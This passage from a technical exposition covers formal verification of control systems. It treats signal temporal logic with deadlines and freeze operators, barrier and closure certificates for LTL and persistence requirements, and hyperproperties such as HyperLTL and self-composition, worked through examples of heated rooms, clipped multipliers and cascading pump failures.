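$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\,\dot x + \frac{\partial h}{\partial t} \ge -\alpha(h).$$

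Suppose the heated room has cooled to 20.5 °C and must be back at 21 °C within ten minutes. With $t$ in minutes, take

$$h(x,t) = x - (20.5 + 0.05\,t).$$

This is a lower limit that rises from 20.5 to 21 °C over the ten minutes. If the controller keeps the room above the moving limit, it meets the deadline. When the room is exactly at the limit, the temperature has to rise by at least 0.05 °C a minute. With the valve fully open it rises by about 0.08 °C a minute at 20.5 °C and 0.07 at 21 °C, so a suitable command always exists. With a deadline of five minutes, the limit would have to rise by 0.1 °C a minute, which is faster than the heater can warm the room, and no other choice of $h$ would help.

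For an "always" formula, the limit stays fixed during the required interval. Lindemann and Dimarogonas combine several requirements with a smooth approximation to the smallest of the corresponding barrier functions, and they drop each function once its deadline has passed.

Their fragment of STL contains "always", "eventually" and "until" with time limits, applied to simple conditions on the state and joined by "and". It does not allow one temporal operator inside another, so it excludes the recovery formula, which has an "eventually" inside an "always". An engineer could start a new moving limit after each disturbance, but would have to show that the controller can meet every limit when disturbances overlap. The fragment also excludes "eventually always", which has no deadline from which to construct a moving limit.

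### Comparing a peak with the last one

The conditions in an STL formula compare the signal with fixed numbers. *On Expressing and Monitoring Oscillatory Dynamics* (Dluhoš, Brim and Šafránek, 2012) argues that plain STL therefore cannot express in general that each peak is higher, or lower, than the last. A formula can describe a particular damped curve with fifteen peaks and troughs by listing them with their heights, but that formula doesn't describe damped curves in general. The paper gives no proof of this limit, and *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators* (Ghorbel and Prabhu, 2024) says only that researchers believe STL cannot express such properties.

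A formula whose conditions all have the form $x \ge c$, for a single signal $x$, cannot always distinguish a growing swing from a shrinking one. The formula contains only finitely many constants $c$, so some interval of values contains none of them. If a growing swing and a shrinking swing both stay inside this interval, each condition is either true throughout both or false throughout both, so the formula holds for both swings or for neither.

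The argument depends on allowing swings of any size. An engineer who knows the signal's range and the smallest growth that matters can approximate the requirement using a fine grid of thresholds, with one clause per threshold. The formula becomes long and must be rewritten for a signal with a different range.

Dluhoš and colleagues instead add a freeze operator, written $*[\ldots]$, and call the extended logic STL*. The operator stores the current value of $x$ under the name $x^*$, and the formula inside the brackets can compare later values with it. They express damped oscillation as

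$$\mathsf G_{[0,60]}\Big(\mathsf F_{[0,10]}\,{*}\big[\mathsf G_{[1,10]}\; x^* \ge x + c\big] \;\wedge\; \mathsf F_{[0,10]}\,{*}\big[\mathsf G_{[1,10]}\; x^* \le x - c\big]\Big).$$

In words, within ten time units of every moment in the first 60, the signal must reach both a high value and a low value. The high must be at least $c$ above all the signal's values from one to ten time units after it, and the low must be at least $c$ below all the values from one to ten time units after it. Because this applies at every moment, the signal must repeatedly fall from highs and rise from lows.

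The constant $c$ sets how strong the damping must be. If $c$ is positive, an oscillation that shrinks by 10% each turn can satisfy the formula only for a limited time, because it eventually shrinks by less than $c$ per turn. If $c = 0$, a constant signal also satisfies the formula.

A formula for growth needs a different arrangement, because at a peak the comparison must be with a later and higher value:

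$$\mathsf G_{[0,35]}\,{*}\big[\mathsf F_{[1,10]}\,(x \ge x^* + c)\;\wedge\;\mathsf F_{[1,10]}\,(x \le x^* - c)\big].$$

From every moment, the signal must rise at least $c$ above its present value and also fall at least $c$ below it, each between one and ten time units later. Every peak must therefore be followed by a higher one, and every trough by a deeper one. A signal that only rises fails the formula because it never falls below its present value. In the ring from the previous section, the growing spiral that starts at radius 0.2 satisfies the formula with $c = 0.05$, and every shrinking spiral fails it at its first peak. The requirement for the bridge is then that this formula be false. The frozen value has the same role as the recorder that stores the last peak, but it is part of the requirement, so the model needs no extra variable.

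Dluhoš and colleagues add that plain STL can express some oscillatory properties if the signal includes its own derivatives at every sample, though these may be hard or impossible to obtain. Brim, Vejpustek and colleagues (2013), in *Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic*, explain why derivatives don't suffice for growing peaks. The first and second derivatives can show that a peak is present and what shape it has, but detecting growth also requires comparing its height with that of another peak at another time.

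### The cost of checking a recorded signal

In 2012, Dluhoš and colleagues tried the freeze operator on a simulated network of three genes in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that repress one another, making protein levels rise and fall. Oscillation was the goal here, and their formulas held for a run with a lasting oscillation and failed for a run with a damped one. But checking one formula on a run of 80 samples took several hours on an ordinary PC, mainly because of the software library that handled the geometry, so it was impractical to search for the model's parameters as they had planned.

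Ghorbel and Prabhu avoid the geometry by treating the signal as a list of samples. A direct search tries every sample as the frozen value, so each additional frozen value multiplies the work by the number of samples. Their method is faster because it works with stretches of the signal over which part of the formula stays true. With two nested frozen values and 10,000 samples, it gives a yes-or-no answer in about three minutes and estimates how far the signal is from changing that answer in about 17. With three nested values, it takes about two and a half minutes for 500 samples and about 22 for 1,000, so doubling the number of samples multiplies the time by roughly nine.

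The growth formula freezes only one value. For that case, Ghorbel and Prabhu cite an algorithm that handles records of 100,000 samples, so the computation needed for monitoring is no longer a serious reason to avoid such requirements. But monitoring checks only the observed run, and showing that every run of a model satisfies a formula requires a certificate.

### Blocking the paths of an automaton

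Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Lamperski (2015), in *Automata Theory Meets Barrier Certificates*, extended barrier certificates to LTL requirements. They build a Büchi automaton for the negation of the requirement. This finite machine reads a trace one label at a time and accepts the trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. The accepted traces are exactly those that violate the requirement, so the system meets the requirement if it can't produce any of them.

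The method lists the paths without repeated states that lead from the automaton's start to an accepting state. On each path, it looks for two consecutive transitions that no run of the system can make in that order. The proof is a barrier certificate that treats all states with the first transition's label as starting states and all states with the second's as forbidden. Blocking one such pair on every path proves the requirement.

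Suppose the heated room must never fall to 21.6 °C once it has reached 22 °C. The automaton for violations accepts once the label "hot" ($x \ge 22$) has occurred and "cold" ($x \le 21.6$) occurs later. It has one accepting path, with one pair to block. With the half-open valve, the function $B(x) = 22 - x$ blocks that pair, since $B$ is at most 0 at every hot temperature and positive at every cold one. The step condition also holds, because the room goes from 22 °C to 22.02 °C, and from any higher temperature to a value above 22.02 °C.

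The room with the crude thermostat violates this requirement. From 21 °C it reaches 22.05 °C in three steps, then falls to 21.50 °C two steps later. Forbidden temperatures alone cannot distinguish the two rooms in this way, but the automaton can, because its state records that the room has already been hot.

The method works much less well when a system is allowed to visit a bad region, but only finitely many times. For example, a countdown has states 3, 2, 1 and 0 and always starts at 3. Each step subtracts 1, except that 0 stays at 0. The bad region is $\{1,2\}$, and the system must eventually stay outside it. The only run is 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, so the requirement holds.

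A barrier certificate can't exclude the region, since the run visits it twice. Blocking transitions also fails. To block entry into the region, a certificate would have to start from every state outside it, which means both 3 and 0, and 3 leads straight into the region. The two states have the same label, although the run reaches 3 before its visits and 0 after them. A certificate can't block moves within the region or out of it either, because the system moves from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 0.

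Unrolling the automaton means making several copies of it so that each copy counts one visit. Murali and colleagues show that a first unrolling can reveal new pairs of labels but further unrollings never do. The certificate for each pair still has to start from all states with a given label, whatever the run did before.

A counter in the state avoids this difficulty. *Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2023) takes its name from the condition that a run visits a set only finitely often. Oumer and colleagues describe the approach as showing that the system visits the region at most a fixed number of times, which the user has to choose. Two is enough for the countdown. For a less transparent system, a failed search might mean that the number was too small, the chosen class of functions was too narrow, or the requirement is false.

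### Certificates on pairs of states

Closure certificates remove the need to guess the number of visits. A closure certificate $T(x,y)$ assigns a number to each pair of states, and this number must be at least 0 whenever the system can get from $x$ to $y$ in one or more steps. It may also be at least 0 for other pairs, just as a barrier certificate may over-approximate the reachable states. To prove that a system visits a region $V$ only finitely often, Murali and colleagues require a bounded function $T$ and a fixed number $\xi > 0$ with three properties:

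- Step: $T(x,x') \ge 0$ whenever $x'$ can follow $x$.
- Chaining: if $x'$ can follow $x$ and $T(x',y) \ge 0$, then $T(x,y) \ge 0$.
- Decrease: for every permitted start $x_0$ and all $y$ and $z$ in $V$, if $T(x_0,y) \ge 0$ and $T(y,z) \ge 0$, then $T(x_0,z) \le T(x_0,y) - \xi$.

For any two states $x_i$ and $x_j$ of a run $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$, with $i < j$, the step condition gives $T(x_{j-1},x_j) \ge 0$. Chaining then gives $T(x_{j-2},x_j) \ge 0$, then $T(x_{j-3},x_j) \ge 0$, and so on back to $T(x_i,x_j) \ge 0$. So $T(x,y) \ge 0$ whenever a run reaches $y$ after $x$.

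Suppose the run visits $V$ infinitely often after the start, at states $y_0, y_1, y_2, \ldots$ in that order. Then $T(x_0,y_i) \ge 0$ for every $i$, and $T(y_i,y_{i+1}) \ge 0$ as well. The decrease condition therefore applies to each visit and the next, which gives

$$T(x_0,y_i) \le T(x_0,y_0) - i\,\xi.$$

For large enough $i$ the right-hand side is negative, which contradicts $T(x_0,y_i) \ge 0$. So the run visits $V$ only finitely often.

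For the countdown, let $T(x,y) = y$ when $y$ is less than $x$, let $T(0,0) = 0$, and let $T = -1$ otherwise:

| $T(x,y)$ | $y=0$ | $y=1$ | $y=2$ | $y=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=3$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| $x=2$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| $x=1$ | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $x=0$ | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The four possible steps have the values $T(3,2) = 2$, $T(2,1) = 1$, $T(1,0) = 0$ and $T(0,0) = 0$, so the step condition holds. The chaining condition holds because each state's row has a value of at least 0 wherever its successor's row does. For the decrease condition, the only pair inside the region with $T(y,z) \ge 0$ is $y = 2$, $z = 1$. From the start, the value falls by 1, from $T(3,2) = 2$ to $T(3,1) = 1$, so the certificate is valid with $\xi = 1$.

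The same method works for the heated room with the half-open valve. Let the region be all temperatures below 21.75 °C. If the room starts at 21 °C, its first seventeen readings are in the region and all later ones are outside it. Let $f(x) = 0.951x + 1.095$ be the next temperature, and let the states run from 21 °C to the resting point near 22.35 °C. Set $T(x,y) = 23 - y$ if $y \ge f(x)$, and $T(x,y) = -1$ otherwise. The step condition holds because $23 - f(x)$ is positive. Chaining holds because the room only warms up, so if $y$ is at least the temperature two steps ahead, it is also at least the temperature one step ahead. Below 21.75 °C each step raises the temperature by at least 0.029 °C, so $T$ falls by at least that much from one visit to the next.

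The proof also limits the number of visits. In the room, $T$ is never above 2 and falls by at least 0.029 with each visit, so there can be at most about 70 visits. In general, if $T$ never exceeds $M$, no run can visit the region more than about $M/\xi$ times. A bounded closure certificate therefore proves a fixed limit for all runs, which is stronger than proving that each run makes finitely many visits. With a visit counter in the state, a forbidden set could express that limit too. So in principle, closure certificates can't prove more than counters and barriers can, but with them the user doesn't have to know the limit beforehand.

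Oumer and colleagues omit the condition that $T$ be bounded. The proof still works as long as $T(x_0,y_0)$ is finite, but the number of visits may then vary without limit from run to run. In practice this makes little difference, because people usually search for polynomials, which are bounded on any closed and bounded set of states.

The same three conditions apply to LTL in general. One combines the system with the automaton for violations, so that each combined state consists of a system state and an automaton state. A closure certificate then shows that every run visits the accepting states only finitely often, so the automaton accepts no run. Murali and colleagues prove that this method works whenever blocking pairs of transitions does.

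### Whether pairs are necessary

A simpler proof also works for the countdown. The ranking function $V(x) = x$ decreases at each visit to the region and never increases, so the visits must end. *Control Closure Certificates* (Murali, Oumer and Zamani, 2025) gives the general rule that visits must end if $V$ is bounded below, never increases at a reachable state, and falls by a fixed amount at each reachable state in the region. Since we rarely know the reachable states exactly, we also need an invariant set that contains them.

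Pairs of states are useful when no single simple $V$ exists but the region divides into parts that each have their own ranking function. Separate ranking functions can fail to rule out an endless loop. Suppose a system alternates forever between two states $a$ and $b$. Neither the step from $a$ to $b$ nor the step from $b$ to $a$ can repeat by itself, so each has a decreasing function, even though the two steps together form a loop. The chaining condition detects the loop because it forces $T(a,a) \ge 0$, and no function can decrease from $a$ to $a$.

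Podelski and Rybalchenko established this principle for computer programs in 2004, and *Control Closure Certificates* applies it to regions made up of finitely many parts. A run that visited the region infinitely often would have to visit at least one part infinitely often, and the ranking function for that part rules this out.

Using pairs of states can also simplify proofs of ordinary safety, where the requirement that $T(x_0,x_u) \le -\xi$ for every start $x_0$ and forbidden state $x_u$ replaces the decrease condition. Murali and colleagues give an example with starts at 1, 3 and 5, forbidden states 2 and 4, and a rule that sends every state to 0. A polynomial barrier certificate must be at most 0 at the starts and positive at the forbidden states, so it has to change sign more times than a quadratic can. The linear function $T(x,y) = -y$ works as a closure certificate. As more starts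 and forbidden states are added in the same pattern, the barrier's degree has to grow without limit, while the closure certificate remains linear.

### Case studies and the price of pairs

To find a certificate, Murali and colleagues choose its general form, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and fit the coefficients at sampled states. An automated solver then searches for a state that violates the conditions. If it finds one, they add it to the samples and repeat. The certificate is valid once the solver proves that no such state exists, but the loop may never end when there are infinitely many states.

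They report three computations on one machine with 64 GB of memory:

| System | State variables | Property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Kuramoto oscillator | 1 | safety | about 10 minutes |
| Two coupled Kuramoto oscillators | 2 | safety, written in LTL | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Two heated rooms | 2 | persistence | about 1.5 hours |

A Kuramoto oscillator is a simple model of a rhythm, such as a generator's rotation, in which the state is the phase of the cycle. For the single oscillator, the paper gives the linear certificate $T(x,y) = 10 - 4.094y$ and reports that a search for a linear barrier certificate had no solution. That isn't good evidence for the advantage of certificates on pairs of states, because a linear barrier certificate does exist. The oscillator starts at phases between about 1.40 and 1.75, and the forbidden phases lie between 2.44 and 2.79. Under the paper's equation,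 any phase from 0 to 2.3 is followed by one between about 1.17 and 2.17, so $B(x) = x - 2.3$ meets all three conditions for a barrier certificate. The paper's search would fail if it required that $B$ never increase, a stricter condition that no linear function can meet here. The example with odd and even numbers supports the paper's claim better.

The example with two heated rooms is a test of persistence itself. Both rooms start between 21 and 24 °C, and the system may visit the states where either room is at 26 °C or below only finitely often. The run starts inside the region it has to leave, so no barrier certificate could exclude that region. The certificate found for this example contains the squares of the temperatures and the larger of the two temperatures, with a decrease of 0.5.

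An hour and a half is a long time for a model with two variables, and the computation grows quickly with the size of the system because a function on pairs of states has twice as many variables as a function on states. For a system with ten variables, checking a polynomial of degree 4 as a sum of squares involves 66 basic terms for a barrier certificate and 231 for a closure certificate. The size of the optimisation problem grows with the square of the number of terms, so it is about twelve times as large for the closure certificate. The decrease condition involves three states at once and is larger still. LTL formulas also require a separate function for each pair of automaton states.

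Sum-of-squares methods also can't handle the "if ... then" in the chaining condition directly, so Murali and colleagues replace it with the inequality $T(x,y) \ge \tau\,T(x',y)$ for a fixed $\tau \ge 0$. This inequality implies the original condition but excludes some valid certificates, so a failed search doesn't show that the requirement is false.

### Several simple functions instead of one

Oumer and colleagues try to reduce the computation by replacing one complicated function with a sequence $T_0, T_1, \ldots, T_k$ of simpler ones. $T_0$ must be at least 0 for states one step apart, $T_1$ for states two steps apart, and so on, while $T_k$ covers all pairs more than $k$ steps apart. Only $T_k$ must satisfy the decrease condition. This is enough because a run that visited the region infinitely often would include an endless series of visits, each more than $k$ steps after the last, and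 $T_k$ rules out such a series.

The number of unknowns grows with the number of functions, but lowering the degree can remove more unknowns than the extra functions add. Another version checks the conditions only on a grid of sampled states. If the conditions hold there with enough margin, and there is a known limit on how quickly the functions can change between neighbouring points, then the conditions hold everywhere. The grid needs many more points for each added variable, so this version doesn't solve the problem of scale.

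Their persistence example is a predator-prey model with three variables, one more than in the example of two heated rooms but far fewer than the ten continuous quantities in Prajna's life support example. Published examples therefore give little reason to expect these methods to work soon for a power grid or a large network of vehicles, at least without dividing the system into parts.

### Choosing the controller as well

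*Control Closure Certificates* extends the method from checking a given controller to finding one. In every state $x$, at least one available command must lead to a next state $x'$ with $T(x,x') \ge 0$. The chaining condition must hold for every such command, so the controller may use any of them. As before, a decrease condition ensures that visits to the region eventually stop.

The method also covers recurrence, the requirement that a system return to a region again and again. An earlier kind of closure certificate requires $T$ to rise by a fixed amount at every step outside the region. If $T$ is bounded, this fails for a system that always returns but takes longer each time, since $T$ would have to rise further each time. Murali and colleagues handle this case by counting visits, with a separate ranking function for each count up to a chosen maximum. The user has to choose that maximum,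 whereas closure certificates had removed the need to choose a number for persistence.

The paper's case study is a two-variable model that can oscillate forever or settle, depending on the command. The paper compares it to an overhead power line swinging in the wind. The first variable starts between 0.8 and 1. The controller must bring the system back within 0.75 of the resting position in both variables infinitely often, and let it visit a region outside this range only finitely often. Cubic polynomials were enough, and the computer ran out of memory above degree 4.

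A second version requires the first variable to eventually stay at or below 0.75 forever. A variable that swings endlessly between −0.7 and 0.7 also meets this requirement. To make the controller damp the swing, one would have to shrink the permitted range around the resting position and search for a new certificate.

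## Hazards visible only by comparing trajectories: hyperproperties

A temporal logic formula applies to each run separately. That is enough to detect an oscillation, but not the amplification in the microphone's loop, because a recording made with one input doesn't show what a slightly different input would have produced.

### Two multipliers

A device stores a number $x$ between −1 and 1. At each step it multiplies $x$ by a fixed factor $a$ and clips the result, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. The clipping makes the interval invariant for every $a$. If $x$ can start anywhere in the interval, the reachable set is the whole interval for both $a = 0.9$ and $a = 1.1$, so no set of forbidden numbers distinguishes these two devices.

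Two runs start 0.1 apart, at 0.05 and −0.05. With $a = 0.9$, the gap shrinks by 10% at each step and is about 0.003 after 32 steps. With $a = 1.1$, it grows by 10% at each step until the clipping stops it. After 32 steps the runs are at 1 and −1, as far apart as the interval allows.

To turn this into a barrier problem, put two copies of the device side by side and treat the pair $(x, y)$ as the state. The permitted starting pairs are those at most 0.1 apart, and the forbidden pairs are those more than 0.1 apart. Take

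$$B(x,y) = (x-y)^2 - 0.01.$$

The function $B$ is at most 0 at every starting pair and positive at every forbidden one. With $a = 0.9$, one step turns $(x-y)^2$ into $0.81\,(x-y)^2$, so $B$ never increases and is a valid barrier certificate for the paired system. With $a = 1.1$, the step condition fails at the pair $(0.05, -0.05)$, where $B = 0$, because the next pair is $(0.055, -0.055)$, where $B = 0.0121 - 0.01 = 0.0021$. No other function would work either, because this next pair is in the forbidden set.

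Each pair here consists of the states of two different runs at the same moment, whereas closure certificates take pairs made up of an earlier and a later state of the same run.

In general, a requirement on single runs can't replace the comparison, but in this example it can. The number 0 is a resting point of both devices. The device with $a = 0.9$ meets the requirement "the distance from 0 never grows", and the device with $a = 1.1$ violates it.

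### Requirements on sets of runs

Clarkson and Schneider give the general definition in *Hyperproperties* (2009). A trace property is a set of traces, and a system meets it if all the system's traces belong to that set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces, and a system meets it if the system's whole set of traces is one of those sets. Every trace property corresponds to a hyperproperty, the set of all its subsets, but some hyperproperties correspond to no trace property.

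Three versions of the multiplier with $a = 1.1$ show why. One always starts at 0.05, one always starts at −0.05, and one may start at either. The requirement is that runs which start at most 0.1 apart stay at most 0.1 apart. The first two versions meet it because they have only one run each, but the third violates it. A trace property equivalent to this requirement would have to contain both the run from 0.05 and the run from −0.05, so the third version would satisfy that property too. Therefore no trace property is equivalent to the requirement, and adding memory of a run's own past to the state doesn't change that.

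Clarkson and Schneider had computer security in mind, where a typical requirement is that a secret must not influence what outsiders see. They also prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty, a counterpart of the theorem Schneider had proved with Alpern for single runs.

Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah (2020), in *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties*, call a hyperproperty a safety hyperproperty if every violation contains a finite set of finite traces such that extending the traces or adding more runs cannot remove the violation. If at most $k$ such traces always suffice, the hyperproperty is *k-safety*. Ordinary safety is the case $k = 1$. One of their examples requires, for every pair of runs, that whenever a label holds in one, it also holds in the other at the same step. If the label is "the valve is open", all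 runs must open and close the valve at the same steps. Two finite traces are enough to show a violation if the valve is open at steps 1 and 2 in one, but open at step 1 and closed at step 2 in the other.

A liveness hyperproperty is one that no finite set of finite traces can rule out. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from security that requires a suitable third run to exist for every offending pair of runs. Adding the missing run removes any violation, even though the condition on the three runs is itself a safety condition.

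### HyperLTL and HyperSTL

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced HyperLTL, which adds names for runs to linear temporal logic. A formula begins with quantifiers, $\forall\pi$ for "for all runs $\pi$" and $\exists\pi$ for "for some run $\pi$", and each label in the rest of the formula carries the name of the run it refers to. For example,

$$\forall\pi\,\forall\pi'\;\; \mathsf G\,(\text{in}_\pi = \text{in}_{\pi'}) \Rightarrow \mathsf G\,(\text{out}_\pi = \text{out}_{\pi'})$$

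requires that runs with the same inputs have the same outputs. Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013), in *A temporal logic of security*, had proposed an earlier version and explained why branching-time logics such as CTL* also fall short. These can quantify over runs, but once a formula moves on to a second run it can no longer refer to the first.

Some requirements mix the quantifiers. For example, "for every run there is another run in which the secret inputs are blank and outsiders see the same thing" has the form $\forall\pi\,\exists\pi'$. Removing runs from a system can break this requirement, because the second run may be among those removed, but it can't break a requirement that contains only "for all".

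For real-valued signals, Nguyen, Kapinski and colleagues (2017), in *Hyperproperties of real-valued signals*, introduced HyperSTL, in which the basic conditions are inequalities between the values of several runs. The requirement on the multiplier, over its first 32 steps, becomes

$$\forall\pi\,\forall\pi'\;\; |x_\pi - x_{\pi'}| \le 0.1 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathsf G_{[0,32]}\,\big(|x_\pi - x_{\pi'}| \le 0.1\big),$$

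where the condition before the arrow concerns the starting moment.

A requirement is easier to write down than to prove. *Verification of Hyperproperties for Uncertain Dynamical Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Anand, Murali and colleagues, 2021) classifies the 2017 work as falsification, a search through simulated runs for a violation. Finding a violation shows that the requirement is false, but the requirement may still be false if the search finds none. *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical System* (2019) treats probabilistic requirements, such as a limit on how sensitive a system is to errors in its model's parameters. Sampling can support such a claim to a chosen level of confidence. That is enough for many purposes, but it isn't a proof about every run.

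### Several copies of one system

The pair of multipliers is an example of *self-composition*, which means running copies of a system side by side. A requirement is 2-safety if two finite traces are always enough to show a violation. Those two traces form one finite run of the paired system, so the requirement becomes an ordinary safety requirement on the pair. For systems that move in steps, history variables can turn that requirement into a set of forbidden states. The same argument works for $k$ traces and $k$ copies, so forbidden states can express every k-safety requirement if the state includes $k$ copies of the system and enough memory.

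Coenen and colleagues note that, for finite systems, checking a formula with only "for all" quantifiers has the same theoretical complexity as checking an LTL formula. However, the composed system is much larger, since a system with a million states has a trillion pairs of states.

Checking some requirements takes far more than two copies of the system. A password checker inevitably reveals something when it rejects a guess, so a sensible requirement limits the leak to $c$ bits. Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah (2019) point out in *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties* that the standard method needs $2^c + 1$ copies to check this limit, or 1,025 copies for ten bits. Their own algorithm avoids the copies by counting the distinguishable runs, but it works on finite systems.

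### What could refute each requirement

The hazards of feedback and cascades lead to several requirements that sound alike but need different evidence:

| Requirement | What is enough to refute it |
|---|---|
| Never more than five units down | one finite run |
| Gain at most 2 | two finite runs |
| One failure brings down at most five others | two finite runs |
| Some finite gain exists | no finite set of finite runs |
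| The resting point is stable | no finite set of finite runs |

The *gain* of a system is the largest ratio of the size of a response to the size of the disturbance that caused it. A gain of at most 2 means that, for any two runs from the same starting state, the outputs never differ by more than twice the largest difference between the inputs so far. Applying this comparison from each vehicle to the next in a line leads to the concept of string stability.

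In the hall with the microphone, let $y$ be the sound level, $u$ the level of the source, and $r$ the fraction of the sound that returns on each pass, so that the next level is $ry + u$. Suppose $r = 0.9$ and the hall starts silent. With a silent source the level stays at 0, and with a steady source of size 1 the next three levels are 1, 1.9 and 2.71. After three passes the levels differ by 2.71 while the sources differ by 1, so these two short records are enough to refute the claim that the gain is at most 2.

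If $r = 0.5$, a certificate on pairs proves the requirement. Suppose the two sources never differ by more than $D$. If the levels differ by at most $2D$, then after one more pass they differ by at most $0.5 \cdot 2D + D = 2D$. So $B(y,y') = (y-y')^2 - 4D^2$ meets the step condition, and the same proof works for every $D$.

Requiring only that some finite gain exists is weaker, and in a deterministic system no finite set of tests can refute it. Any finite set of finite records has a largest ratio of output difference to input difference, and the true gain could be a larger finite number. HyperLTL can't express the requirement directly because its quantifiers range over runs, not numbers. Engineers can make the requirement refutable by choosing a maximum gain, just as adding a deadline turns "eventually" into a safety property.

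A certificate can nevertheless prove that a finite gain exists without anyone choosing the number first. Suppose a function $V$ of pairs of states is 0 when the two states are equal, is never less than the difference between the outputs, and satisfies

$$V(\text{next pair}) \le \rho\,V(\text{pair}) + c\,|u - u'|$$

for some constants $c \ge 0$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1, with $\rho < 1$. If the inputs never differ by more than $D$, then $V$ never exceeds $cD(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \cdots) = cD/(1-\rho)$, so the gain is at most $c/(1-\rho)$. For the microphone, $V = |y - y'|$ works with $\rho = r$ and $c = 1$, which gives the familiar $1/(1-r)$. When all the sound returns, $r = 1$ and the proof fails, as it should.

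*Lyapunov stability* of a resting point requires that for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that every run starting within $\delta$ of the point stays within $\varepsilon$ of it. For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ this is a safety requirement, which one bad run refutes. But no finite set of recorded runs can refute stability itself, because a smaller $\delta$ might still work. For example, the multiplier with $a = 1.1$ is unstable at 0, and a run from 0.001 passes 0.5 after 66 steps, but a device that behaved identically in that test and stayed still whenever it started within a millionth of 0 would be stable. A proof can cover all tolerances at once. For $a = 0.9$ the distance from 0 never grows, so $\delta = \varepsilon$ works for every $\varepsilon$.

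### One failure and its consequences

Suppose eight pumps share a load of 8 units equally, and each pump trips when its share exceeds 1.1 units. If one pump breaks, the other seven must each carry 8/7, or about 1.14 units, so they all trip. In a second case, lightning damages all eight pumps separately. Both cases end with all eight pumps down. A requirement that no more than five pumps ever be down at once forbids a set of states, and both cases violate it.

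Showing that one failure *caused* the others requires comparing the day with a version in which that failure did not occur but everything else outside the system, including the weather and any other external faults, was the same. Without that failure, all eight pumps would have kept running on the day of the overload, but the other seven would still have been down on the day of the lightning. The requirement "one failure brings down at most five others" therefore limits the difference between two runs, and the overload violates it while the lightning doesn't.

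For a deterministic model this is a 2-safety requirement, and a barrier on two copies of the pump station can express it. A pair of states is forbidden if more than five of the other pumps are down in the copy with the failure but running in the copy without it. The model must distinguish external faults from their consequences, because only the external fault under test may differ between the two copies. In a real incident only one of the two runs takes place and the other must be simulated, so the causal claim depends on the model as well as the record.

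### When a known baseline makes one run enough

A second copy is unnecessary if its behaviour is known beforehand. If pumps never fail without an external fault, all eight keep working in the undisturbed run. It is then enough to add a counter of external faults to the state and forbid every state in which the counter is 1 and more than six pumps are down. This no longer works after two or more external faults, because the counter doesn't record which fault brought down which pump. A planned flight path can also serve as a baseline. If the state includes a clock, the distance from the plan at each moment is an ordinary function of the state.

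In a linear system, the difference between two runs is also a run, and its input is the difference between the two inputs. So if a hall with linear acoustics starts silent and a source of size at most $D$ never produces a level above $2D$, the gain is at most 2 for all pairs of runs. The STL formula that limits a bridge's displacement in a wind of limited strength likewise bounds the gain for all pairs of runs if the bridge is linear and starts at rest.

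Nonlinear systems can behave differently away from the baseline. Suppose a device outputs 0 when its input is between 0 and 0.5, and 1 when its input is 0.5 or more. Compared with the baseline of no input and no output, the output is never more than twice the input. But the inputs 0.499 and 0.5 differ by 0.001 while their outputs differ by 1, a ratio of 1,000, and this ratio grows without limit as the lower input approaches 0.5. Only a comparison of two disturbed runs shows this. For complex systems, the undisturbed run is also often not known in advance.

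Comparing runs takes more care when a system can respond differently to the same input. Coenen and colleagues use a requirement called robust cleanness. For any two runs, there must be a third with the same inputs as the second, whose outputs stay within a fixed distance of the first run's outputs unless the inputs have already differed by more than a threshold. The third run allows for ordinary variation in the system's responses. The requirement rules out unexpected jumps in output, such as those a manufacturer might have hidden in a product's software.

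### Augmented barrier certificates

Anand and colleagues extend barrier certificates to HyperLTL on continuous states. Their systems evolve in discrete steps, $x' = f(x,w)$, where $w$ is an external input. For a formula over $p$ runs, they take the product of $p$ copies of the system. The basic requirement they prove is *conditional invariance*, which means that if the product ever enters a set $A$, it never afterwards enters a set $C$. They obtain $A$ and $C$ from an automaton that recognizes violations of the formula, using the same transition-blocking method as for LTL.

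An *augmented barrier certificate* is a barrier certificate $B$ on the product, with $A$ as the starting states and $C$ as the forbidden ones. If the formula contains only "for all", $B$ must not increase at any step, whatever the inputs. A formula of the form $\forall\pi_1\,\exists\pi_2$ leads to a weaker condition: for every $x_1$, every $w_1$ and every $x_2$, there must be some $w_2$ with

$$B\big(f(x_1,w_1),\,f(x_2,w_2)\big) \le B(x_1,x_2).$$

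We can read this as a game in which, at each step, an opponent moves the first copy and a helper then chooses an input for the second. If the helper can always choose an input that keeps $B$ from increasing, it can build the required second run step by step. The condition must hold for every $x_2$, even though the formula requires only that some second run exist, because the helper chooses only the inputs and must still have a good move from whatever state the second copy reaches.

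Winning the game is sufficient but not necessary for the property to hold. Suppose every sequence of zeros and ones is a run, and the property requires that for every run there is another whose first digit equals the second digit of the original. The property holds because every sequence is a run, but a helper who must choose the first digit before seeing the opponent's second can only guess. Coenen and colleagues solve this for finite systems by adding prophecy variables, which give the helper the information it needs about the opponent's future moves. Prophecy variables are the counterpart of history variables, and the user can supply them by hand.

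Proving a whole formula usually means blocking several paths through the automaton, and separate certificates for these paths may rely on conflicting choices of input. For example, if the second copy stands between two forbidden regions, one certificate might show that it can avoid the left region by always moving right, and another that it can avoid the right region by always moving left. Together they don't show that it can avoid both, since the helper can choose only one input at a time. A common certificate for both regions would show this, because it provides one input that works for both. Formulas with only "for all" don't have this problem because the helper has no inputs to choose.

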